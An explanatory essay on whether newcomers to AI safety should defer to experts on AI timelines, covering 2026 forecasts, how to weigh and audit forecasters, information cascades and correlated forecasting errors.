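# Whether newcomers to AI safety should defer to experts on AI timelines

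## The choice and the terms used to discuss it

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. People in the field worry most about systems that would match or outdo humans at nearly all intellectual work, and nobody knows when those will arrive. Newcomers have to plan years of training despite this uncertainty. Some advisers tell them to adopt the forecasts of people who have studied the question for a long time, while others tell them to form their own view first. People have debated this since 2020 on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two sites where much of the field discusses its ideas publicly.

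Suppose a final-year computer science student has two offers: a doctorate in machine learning, which would take five or six years and prepare her to lead research, and a junior post at a safety organisation, starting in the spring. The doctorate makes more sense the longer advanced AI takes to arrive, so she looks for a forecast. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) interviewed two well-known forecasters together. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects superintelligence in 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median estimate for full automation. These dates are 13 years apart, more than twice the length of the doctorate.

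### Timelines, deference and the two kinds of view

An AI timeline is a person's set of probabilities for when AI will reach a stated level of ability. People often shorten it to a median, the year by which they think AI is as likely as not to have reached that level, but this leaves out how the probability is spread across years. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story of superhuman AI arriving soon, and many readers took the title for a prediction of the date. Seven months later the team added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the other 80% thinly over 2028 to 2060 has 2027 as the most likely year and a median well after it.

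Deference means moving one's belief towards another person's because of who holds it, without assessing that person's reasons. Accepting an expert's argument after checking it is not deference, even if the conclusion is the same. A person's inside view, or independent impression, is what they believe based on arguments and models they have assessed themselves. Their all-things-considered view also gives weight to what others believe.

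Suppose the student has read enough about computing costs and training data to reach an inside view with a median of 2040. Several people with far more experience expect AI much sooner, and after giving their views some weight, she arrives at an all-things-considered median of 2033. She should plan with 2033. But if a friend asks what her own reading suggests, the useful answer is 2040. A friend who hears only 2033 may take it as new evidence for an early date, when the shift from 2040 mostly reflects forecasters the friend has already counted.

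Her median moves from 2040 to 2033 when she takes a weighted average of her own probabilities and those of the forecasters she trusts. Suppose her own analysis gives a 20% chance of arrival by the end of 2033, and theirs gives 63%. With a weight of 30% on her own view and 70% on theirs, her combined probability is 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.63, or about 0.50, which makes 2033 the new median. Equal weights would give only about 42% by 2033, and a later median. The degree of deference can therefore be expressed as a number, although hardly anyone in the debate writes down the weights they use.

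Forecasting researchers use "inside view" differently, to mean judging a case by its particulars instead of by base rates, which are how often similar cases turned out a certain way. In that sense, a builder takes the inside view when estimating a job's finish date from the plans, and the outside view when estimating it from how long the last twenty jobs took. The two usages can conflict. If the student checks for herself how long earlier technologies took to mature and bases her timeline on that, a forecasting researcher would call it an outside view, but on LessWrong it would count as her inside view because she did the assessing.

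### The case for each side

One argument for deference is that nobody has time to reason from first principles about every important question, and society largely depends on trust in people who know more. On most subjects a newcomer can find someone who has better judgement than she does, and who has information she could not work out by thinking alone. Averages of many forecasts, and prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, have outperformed individuals, including clever ones who expected to do better. People who know less about a subject are also worse at spotting faults in their own reasoning about it, a problem known as the Dunning-Kruger effect.

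People who oppose deference can grant nearly all of this. They reply that deference is easy where experts agree, but experts disagree about AI timelines. The field may also be too young for real expertise to have formed, since nobody has been able to learn from watching a series of civilisations build advanced AI. And expert consensus has sometimes been badly wrong in ways that people reasoning from scratch caught. That last point is weaker than it sounds, because nobody counts the people who reasoned from scratch and went wrong, and a chain of plausible steps can lead to an absurd conclusion. The serious difficulty is that experts disagree, so the student cannot adopt all of their views.

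Neither "think for yourself" nor "defer to the experts" is a definite policy. Nobody recommends the literal version of the first, in which a newcomer would ignore every existing forecast, learn machine learning from nothing, build her own model of how AI ability grows with computing power, and use it to predict a date. The second doesn't specify which experts. They might be the users of Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, or Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, or a typical machine learning professor who has spent twenty minutes on the question. To defer, she first has to make a substantial judgement about what to trust. If she picks superforecasters, people selected for accuracy in forecasting tournaments, she is relying on a track record, mostly on short-term questions. If she picks the heads of AI companies, she is relying on their private information,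 and if she picks the typical LessWrong reader, on that community's habits of reasoning.

That judgement can shift the answer by decades. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey round from April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Allowing for the 20% chance that the panel doesn't reach this agreement before 2100, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). A straight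 line between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065 puts even odds at about 2057.

These answers are already out of date. The experts' median forecast was that, at the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had already measured 3.1 hours. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that they underestimated progress nearly everywhere, with superforecasters and the general public the furthest behind.

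One contributor to the debate, only half joking, considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the chosen forecaster's view. Pure deference leads to roughly this policy when a newcomer thinks she cannot judge which experts are more reliable. Even if she is right about that, the policy is poor because it ignores five of the six forecasts. She could instead average the forecasters' probabilities and plan for the full range of timelines.

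### Forecasts in November 2026

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) recounts that many forecasters revised their dates that month in response to a METR report on Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. After three months inside the company, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

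In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) read METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of under 4%. John Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts now think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Patel also changed position in an essay of 13 November, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).

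| Forecaster | Milestone | Probability or date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI | Likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In August the most bullish member gave even odds before 2029 | Chiefly METR's report |
| Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Chiefly METR's report |
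| Experts, according to Croxton | Superintelligent AI | Possibly as soon as 2027 | AI is speeding up research, which could become a runaway loop |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027. Earlier in the year, at least "the better part of a decade" away | AI's rapid advance in mathematics, and signs that it is speeding up AI research |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027, though not far under | Past data are noisy, and small changes in acceleration move the date a great deal |
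| Ege Erdil, in conversation with Patel | Full automation | Median 2040, with about 20% on an intelligence explosion before 2029 | Too little evidence that AI can keep accelerating AI research on a fixed stock of computing power |

Erdil's and Kokotajlo's views are closer than their predicted dates suggest. Their main dispute is over what researchers call a software-only singularity. In that scenario, the supply of chips stays fixed and the supply of outside data stays roughly fixed, but AI finds ways to use the same chips more efficiently for AI research. This produces better AI, which finds further efficiencies. If the loop continues through many orders of magnitude of improvement before it fizzles out, it might compress ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

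A median exaggerates that kind of difference. Suppose the loop would bring full automation before 2029, and that without it the date would fall somewhere in the following decades. A forecaster who gives the loop a 55% chance has a median before 2029. One who gives it 20% needs another 30 points from the slow scenario to reach the median, which can easily push it to 2040. Patel noted that the two men saw no huge difference between their probabilities. This helps the student, who can ask how likely the loop is instead of choosing between 2027 and 2040, and can read evidence on both sides.

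Patel's change of mind depends on whether AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI now excels. Patel says that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel grants that these successes tend to be on problems somebody else has posed, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions of its own. But an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new training recipe works, and seldom needs a new theory to find out. Persistent search through well-posed problems would therefore help more there than in mathematics. The argument is good for the parts of AI research where a quick experiment settles the matter, but weaker where experiments are slow or expensive, or where the hard part is deciding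 what to try.

Some of the spread in the table reflects different milestones rather than disagreement. Mowshowitz lists six events that people may have in mind when they talk about timelines, including AI taking over AI research, the first large effects on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to excel in only one occupation, while "full automation" seems to cover every occupation, and the survey panel's AGI must also be on sale at a tolerable price. These events could be years apart, or only months apart if a superhuman researcher quickly builds its own successors. In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still held that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity in ordinary jobs. A person can believe that and still expect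 AI research to be automated early.

Forecasts also differ in the conditions they assume. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a summary by Patel in which Christiano, a long-standing alignment researcher, puts the chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three. That figure assumes that nobody slows development down. If the student thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a slowdown that would prevent this outcome, her figure should be a quarter (3/4 × 1/3), even if she trusts Christiano completely.

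Any number she copies will also go out of date. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than give it up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported timelines only slightly shorter than before and somewhat more confidence in them. The November jump followed within three months. Lifland and colleagues published the new forecast in a hurry, warned of possible modelling errors that they thought unlikely to change the main conclusions, and could not settle why their earlier model had failed. Their methods gave dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. A student who had copied the August forecast without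 its reasons could not have told whether METR's report should shift her estimate by a month or by two years.

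## How much to work out oneself and whom to trust for the rest

*Dangers of deference* (2022) points out that borrowed opinions lack the detailed reasoning behind them, so the people who hold them cannot act on them well or revise them correctly. But the student would need years to work everything out, and the junior post starts in the spring. She has to decide which parts of the question to work out herself.

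### Four reasons to form a view

Neel Nanda faced the same problem as a newcomer and wrote about it two years later, while a researcher at Anthropic. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, he recalls hearing that he needed an inside view. He took this to mean that he had to decide, before graduating, whether AI safety mattered and which line of research was best. The pressure nearly made him give up on the field.

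Nanda now sees four reasons for forming one's own view and weights them very unequally. He is mostly unconvinced by accuracy, the obvious reason, because he can usually find several people who are smarter than him and have thought about a problem for longer, and average their beliefs. He gives a little weight to community health, since a newcomer may spot a hole that better researchers have missed, but he would spend at most 5% of his effort on it. Motivation matters most to him because he struggles to work on things he doesn't believe in, though he says people differ in this. Research quality comes second, because researchers make many small decisions every day and make them better when they clearly understand why the work matters and what is going on.

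On this ranking, a newcomer has only a modest reason to work out her own AI timeline. An average of good forecasters will probably be more accurate than she is, and few daily research decisions depend on whether her median estimate is 2033 or 2036. A better reason is motivation. If she turns down a doctorate because of a date she doesn't really believe, she may not stick with what she chose instead.

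Nanda uses an example to show how the most reasonable beliefs can differ from the most useful ones for doing research. He imagines ten good researchers who all believe different things. He would give each a 10% chance of being right, but he would get far more research done by picking one at random, adopting that person's views completely and joining their research programme.

Committing to one approach has an advantage because each approach takes time to learn. Suppose that exactly one of the ten is right, that each takes three months to learn, and that the student has a year. If she commits to one, she has nine months for productive work and a 10% chance of having picked the right approach, for an expected 0.9 useful months. If she divides the year equally, she spends about five weeks on each approach, finishes learning none of them and produces nothing. If the approaches took no time to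 learn, both plans would give an expected 1.2 useful months.

This reasoning doesn't apply to timelines, because adopting a single forecaster's date doesn't make anyone more productive. The student therefore gains nothing by ignoring the other forecasters. She can work within one mentor's approach and still use averaged probabilities to choose between the doctorate and the job. Similarly, Nanda tries hard to form his own views but defers a lot when he makes big decisions.

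### Questions, paraphrases and an hour of writing

Nanda forms his views mainly by talking to people. He asks researchers how, concretely, their work reduces the risk from AI, where they disagree most with their colleagues, and why they aren't working on some alternative. Then he summarizes their answers in his own words and asks what he has got wrong. Experts find it easier to correct a summary than to teach from scratch, and by summarizing he quickly notices which steps he cannot explain. He also looks for cruxes, which are beliefs a person couldn't give up without changing their mind about what to work on. He expects about 90% of his doubts to reveal a gap in his own knowledge and 10% to reveal something the expert missed.

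He also recommends sitting down alone with a blank document for an hour and writing out the case for AI safety as the most important problem to work on. Anyone who runs out of things to write should go back, challenge whatever seems doubtful and add the counterarguments. The student could do the same for her timeline, then take the weakest steps in her argument to somebody who disagrees with her.

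Nanda would spend about 10% of his working time, or half a day a week, on such questions in the long run, and more when a career decision is close. He compares forming an inside view to doing a doctorate, which takes several years to give someone a real understanding of one narrow area. The question of whether advanced AI threatens humanity's survival is harder than most thesis topics, and he was still very confused after more than a year of full-time safety research.

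Many steps will therefore stay unexamined. Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, advises people to keep track of the ones they take on trust. The idea comes from proof assistants, programs such as Lean that check mathematical proofs. A Lean user can type "sorry" in place of a missing step, and the program will check the rest. The user then knows whether the overall structure works and what remains to be proved.

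Shlegeris learned this from his own mistake of treating a sketch of an argument as a complete one. A short argument first convinced him that AI safety research was useful, because superintelligence would be a big deal and nobody knew how to choose a good goal for it. He later noticed that he had also assumed, among other things, that no other upheaval would come first and that people could do useful work before they knew what the technology would look like. He still accepts the conclusion and thinks the objections have good answers.

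The student's list for her 2033 median might look like this:

- AI companies will keep adding computing power for several years. She has checked the spending figures herself.
- AI is already speeding up AI research. She trusts METR's estimate.
- The speed-up will continue even if the supply of chips doesn't grow. She trusts Kokotajlo.
- An AI that excels at AI research will soon excel at most other intellectual work. She had not noticed that she was assuming this.

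When METR publishes a new estimate of the present speed-up, she can revise that step and see that she still relies only on Kokotajlo for the claim that the speed-up will last. But a list like this can make a belief look more fragile than it is. Shlegeris thinks that real-life conclusions should usually rest on many arguments weighed together, so losing one of them should often shift a belief only a little.

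### A newcomer who tried and failed

Nanda had unusually good access to experts. He did three AI safety internships in a year and then worked alongside Chris Olah, an established researcher. *How I failed to form views on AI safety* (Hyvärinen, 2022) describes a similar effort by someone with little contact with the field's professionals. Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen was a data scientist in Finland with a degree in machine learning, and she helped organise the national group for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. For years she avoided the subject, telling herself she knew too little or lacked the talent to work on it. Then someone told her they had begun to take AI risk less seriously because she knew about AI and didn't seem to think it important, but she had never really formed the view they were deferring to.

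In 2021 she set out to form one. She read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and came away less worried. She preferred Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, but the problem still seemed very far from any method she knew. She then took an introductory course on AI safety, where she asked three people with machine learning backgrounds what had convinced them, and all three named *Superintelligence*.

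During the course she noticed she had started to play a part. She used the right slang and referred to the right readings, and after meetings she felt relieved that nobody had noticed. New arguments changed the opinions she voiced but hardly affected what she believed. She also realised she was afraid of concluding that AI risk didn't matter, because she liked the movement and its members took the risk seriously. At the end she still had no coherent view and could not explain why other people were convinced.

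Hyvärinen is only one person, and she was asking whether AI is dangerous, not when it will arrive. Still, two books and a course did not solve her problem, and her friends had often answered her doubts by sending another link. She decided she needed safer, more personal conversations, in which both people could say what they actually believed. Nanda's paraphrasing works only if the other person is willing to hear "I don't find this convincing" and keep talking.

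### What different roles require

*Deference Culture in EA* (Joey, 2022) compares a driver who has never looked under the bonnet with a hobbyist who has spent thousands of hours learning about cars. Telling both to defer less to mechanics would be bad advice for at least one of them. Likewise, telling all newcomers to AI safety to defer less on timelines would be bad advice for some of them, because they have different jobs in mind.

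Nanda says research assistants, engineers and operations staff can do excellent work without an inside view. They can find someone capable whom they trust, explain their situation and follow the advice, and the main risk is that they lose motivation. People who choose their own research projects need more than trusted advice. Shlegeris once asked an AI safety researcher how a project would help align powerful AI if it went as well as possible, and the researcher had not really thought about it. People who introduce others to the field can leave hard technical questions open, but Nanda wants them to make clear which claims they have thought through and which they are repeating.

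Employees can also defer without changing their beliefs. Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Deferring*, distinguishes adopting a view because someone knows better from going along with it because that person has authority. If the student takes the junior post and her manager plans every project around 2028, she can work to that date because teams need a common plan. She has no reason to change her own probabilities unless she thinks the manager knows more about timelines.

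### Grounds for trusting an expert

In 2026 an AI forecaster argued that superforecasters' views on AI should carry almost no weight, and began by listing four grounds for deferring to anyone:

- They have a visibly good track record on the exact subject. People with good judgement in their own field often have wild opinions outside it.
- Their profession selects strongly for true beliefs about the subject. Mathematicians qualify because others can check their proofs. Philosophers and sociologists qualify much less.
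- They regularly make sound arguments and very few bad ones. Someone whose mind they have often changed for good reasons can then trust their conclusions without following every step.
- They are much more intelligent than the listener and probably honest. Even this can fail, since many of the cleverest people of a few centuries ago were superstitious.

Nanda also suggests asking whether the experts would find out if they were wrong. Cambridge mathematicians get clear feedback about proofs but very little about the best way to teach undergraduates, so Nanda would defer to them on proofs but not on teaching.

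The forecaster thinks superforecasters fail on all four grounds. They have badly underestimated AI progress, and forecasting tournaments select less strongly than mathematics does. Their main arguments about AI risk tend to rest on base rates, such as how rarely new technologies have caused extinction. And they are not so much cleverer than others in the field that their intelligence alone is reason to trust them. A former Metaculus employee agreed, having found that many professional forecasters barely knew the arguments for expecting AI to transform the world and had no interest in them.

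A defender of superforecasters replied that AI's effects depend on technical progress, regulation and how fast businesses adopt it, and that nobody has a proven record in all three. The lack of proven experts also weakens the case for trusting one's own view. The defender would therefore start from the superforecasters' estimates and move towards those of AI specialists as evidence accumulates that the specialists have a better record. The defender also called part of the forecaster's case circular, because the forecaster rejects superforecasters for reasoning badly about AI but judges their reasoning by views the superforecasters dispute.

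The forecaster admitted using personal views to dismiss the superforecasters' views, but denied that the case was circular. The forecaster replied that sound arguments are one good reason to defer to someone, and that listeners have to judge soundness by their own inside view. That is true, but a newcomer may judge technical arguments poorly, and if she trusts only people whose arguments sound right to her, she will mostly trust people who already agree with her. She can reduce the problem with checks that don't depend on who is right. She can ask a forecaster to explain the best argument for the opposite view, and see whether its supporters accept the explanation. The Metaculus employee's complaint also doesn't depend on who is right, because someone who has never heard an argument has not rejected it. She can also look at dated predictions.

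Newcomers may also come to consider deferring to AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) expected these systems to match the best human forecasters in about six months. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, from Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters, is more cautious. It reports their warning that an early AI victory on ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting, could reflect the test's design more than skill. Even if AI systems did match superforecasters, that would not settle much about timelines, because the superforecasters' own reliability on that subject is disputed.

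### The forecasters' record on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* can be used to check the claim about track records. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and domain experts, and has since scored 38 of the 172 questions. Four of the scored outcomes were about AI benchmarks and competitions.

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
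|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters did worse than the experts on all four, although they matched them across all 38 questions. Their caution helped on some other questions. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50, and it actually cost $7.50. A student who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed that superforecasters did worse on the four questions that matter to her.

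The defender of superforecasters had asked how much such results should change anyone's mind, and the table allows a rough answer. For each outcome, the experts' probability was between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. If the four outcomes were independent evidence, she could multiply these ratios and get about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But general progress in language models probably lies behind all four, and if she counts them as one surprise of average size, they favour the experts by only about 2.8 to 1. If she began 80% confident that superforecasters were the better guide to AI progress, she should now be about 59% confident counting one surprise, or 6% counting four. The right figure is somewhere between, so she should shift noticeably towards the experts, but she has little basis for ignoring superforecasters altogether.

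The experts did poorly too, giving these outcomes less than a one-in-four chance on average. Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute found no relation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about long-run risks, so the student cannot assume that the participants who were most accurate on those questions made the best long-run forecasts.

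Forecasters with short timelines have made the opposite mistake. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in its *AI 2027* scenario.

Nanda, Shlegeris and Hyvärinen all argue from experience, and none cites a comparison between newcomers who deferred and those who did not. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* offers some indirect evidence from 421 people who made predictions for the end of 2025. About 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Their median forecasts were close on several benchmarks. For example, they expected 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best model scored 40.7%. They did much worse on the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies, expecting $16 billion when the result was $30.4 billion.

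So a group made up largely of junior people can forecast benchmarks well a year ahead. But the survey doesn't show whether they thought for themselves or copied good sources. Epoch AI compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found no significant difference in how accurately they forecast the benchmarks. One year of benchmark results therefore gave the student little reason to prefer either camp.

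### Auditing one expert

Eliezer Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone, and many newcomers give his views great weight. After Yudkowsky wrote that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, Ben Garfinkel examined his record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022). Garfinkel argues that people should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of other intelligent people who have studied the subject at length.

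Two of Yudkowsky's predictions with specific dates had clearly failed. In 1999, aged about 20, he guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and he expected it to lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Both predictions were dramatic and too early, which makes them relevant to anyone thinking of adopting his present views.

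Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. Readers cannot calculate a success rate from two failures without knowing how many predictions Yudkowsky made. Garfinkel later conceded that he had not properly supported his conclusion about how much to defer, and that he should have explained that he used the examples that came to mind after he had read old papers and mailing lists. He was also willing to drop another example, about a theoretical argument for AI risk. He still held that Yudkowsky tends to make dramatic and overconfident predictions. Anyone who reviews Kokotajlo's or Erdil's predictions in the same way should decide which ones to count before looking up how they turned out.

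In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected to the method. He thinks that deference mainly helps people decide which ideas to take seriously, and that calibration, or how well stated probabilities match what happens, is a poor guide to that. He argued that people who develop new ideas will make some bad predictions, while cautious people may avoid them by never making a big claim. Someone who always reports an all-things-considered view will also look better calibrated than someone who reports an inside view, even if the second person supplied the ideas. Ngo would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still give his worldview substantial weight.

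Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, replied that this suits people whose job is to produce new ideas, but that people making decisions now need the probabilities. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, work to prevent extinction by engineered pandemics matters in only one case in 10,000, compared with half of cases if the chance is 50%.

Ngo answered with a calculation about whether to fund an organisation to support Yudkowsky. In his example, the organisation's value depends on whether Yudkowsky's main claims are right, which Yudkowsky thinks is 90% likely and Ngo 10%. Ngo halves Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, then gives it 30% of the weight and his own figure 70%. The result is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 20%. This is twice Ngo's own figure, but he considers the difference small compared with the other uncertainties in making grants.

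The student may well choose the job if the chance that advanced AI arrives before she finishes her doctorate is 40% instead of 20%. For that choice, she should give most weight to forecasters who have been well calibrated on AI questions. When she decides what to work on, a badly calibrated thinker with original ideas may be worth more of her time.

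## Checking whether agreeing forecasts are independent

Suppose the student follows five forecasters with good records on AI, and all five expect advanced AI before 2032. If each reached that forecast independently, their agreement is strong evidence. The evidence is much weaker if some copied the others, if all five repeated one person's estimate, or if they all relied on the same mistaken assumption. She can estimate how much each of these problems weakens the evidence with simple arithmetic.

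### Copying earlier choices

An information cascade begins when people have good reason to copy earlier choices and so stop adding their own information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents a simple model of this. People choose in turn between two options. Each person has a private clue about which option is better and sees all the earlier choices, but not the clues behind them.

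Suppose the options are the doctorate and the job, and each clue is right 70% of the time. The first newcomer follows her clue. The second also follows hers, because if it conflicts with the first newcomer's choice, the two clues cancel out and she breaks the tie with her own. Suppose both take the job. The third newcomer can infer two clues in favour of the job, so she takes it even if her own clue favours the doctorate. The fourth learns nothing from the third's choice, because the third would have taken the job either way. She therefore infers the same two clues and takes the job too, as does everyone after her.

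The first two newcomers are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise they choose differently, their clues cancel out, and the third is in the same position as the first. A cascade eventually forms, and it is wrong with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. In the original model, people break ties by tossing a coin, which raises the figure to about 25% because later newcomers can mistake a choice made by coin toss for one based on a clue.

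A newcomer relying only on her own clue would be wrong 30% of the time, so she does better by copying others. But once the first two newcomers have agreed, the hundredth is no more likely to be right than the third. If 21 newcomers had written down their clues and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than 3% of the time. Copying is sensible for each newcomer, but it leaves those who come later worse off.

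A slightly better-informed leader can make matters worse. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of the research that followed, describes a case where such a person chooses first. If the leader's clue is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, the second newcomer should follow the leader even when their own clue points the other way. Everyone after them does the same, so the whole group is wrong together 29% of the time. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which reduced this kind of influence. A research team could likewise ask its newest members for their timelines before the director gives hers.

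Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the idea by paying people to guess which of two urns an experimenter was using. Each participant saw a private draw from the urn and knew the earlier guesses. When those guesses leaned far enough one way to make copying rational, cascades formed in most rounds. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether people copied because they had weighed the probabilities correctly. They found little sign of it, and the rule "follow your own signal" explained the choices better. If newcomers behave like this, their choices carry more information than the model predicts. But professionals may still copy too much. The 2021 review cites a field experiment in which traders at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistakes instead of their own information.

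The model fits career choices better than detailed forecasts because it assumes that people see only what others chose, not how confident they were. Suppose instead that each newcomer announces her probability that the job is the better option. After two clues in favour of the job, that probability is 84%. The third newcomer would announce 93% if her clue agreed and 70% if it didn't. She would take the job either way, but later newcomers could infer her clue from her probability and use it.

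Vague answers lose much of this benefit. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which people whose clues are right 70% of the time can answer only 0, ½ or 1, and the penalty grows faster than the error. They all choose ½, so nobody learns from anyone else's answer. With five evenly spaced answers, the typical final error falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2. So when several friends leave their doctorates for safety jobs, the student should be wary of treating each departure as a separate judgement about timelines. She would learn more by asking them for their probabilities.

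### Counting one report three times

Precise numbers help a newcomer only if she can tell whose information they contain. Suppose she gives advanced AI a 20% chance of arriving before 2030, or odds of 1 to 4. She then hears that an expert expects it by then, and she trusts the expert enough to triple her odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%.

Now suppose she hears this from three friends, none of whom mentions the expert. If she treats each friend's view as separate evidence and triples her odds each time, they rise from 1:4 to 27:4, and her probability rises from 20% to 87%. She would then be planning around early arrival, which she had thought unlikely, because of one expert's opinion.

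The friends may also have evidence of their own. If each has noticed something that should multiply her odds by 1.2, she should count the expert's evidence once, then add each friend's own evidence. Her odds are then 0.25 × 3 × 1.2³, or about 1.3 to 1, which is a probability of 56%. If she treated each friend's whole opinion as new, she would reach 92%, which is too high. To avoid this mistake, she has to know which part of each opinion came from the expert.

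### Mistakes that forecasters share

Forecasters can make the same mistake even if they have never spoken to each other. Ten people might build separate models that all assume spending on computing will keep growing at its recent rate. If spending stalls, all ten predictions will be too early. Naming sources would not reveal the problem, because none of the forecasters copied another.

Statisticians measure this with the correlation between the forecasters' errors, written ρ. In the simplest case, a correlation of 0.5 means that half of the variance in each person's error comes from a cause they all share. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

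n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 3 forecasters are worth | 10 forecasters are worth | 100 forecasters are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten forecasts is less accurate than the average of two independent ones, and adding more forecasters can never make it more accurate than that. If each forecaster's typical error is 10 years, the average of ten forecasts has a typical error of about 3 years when they are independent and more than 7 years when the correlation is 0.5.

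The student should therefore look for people who use different methods. If she has ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 1.8 independent forecasters. Adding ninety more of the same kind would raise that to only 2.0, while adding one equally accurate forecaster with unrelated errors would raise it to 2.8, if she weighted that forecast properly. She can't calculate the exact discount for AI timelines because she has no measured correlation, but even moderate correlation makes agreement among many forecasters much weaker evidence.

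### Whose timelines people repeat

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (Clarke, 2022), Sam Clarke suspected that few people who stated timelines had formed an independent impression. They might be treating each other's views as separate evidence when all of those views came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Clarke worried that hearing the same views repeatedly would make people in the field think they had nearly settled the question, and that groups of friends would converge on a date for no good reason.

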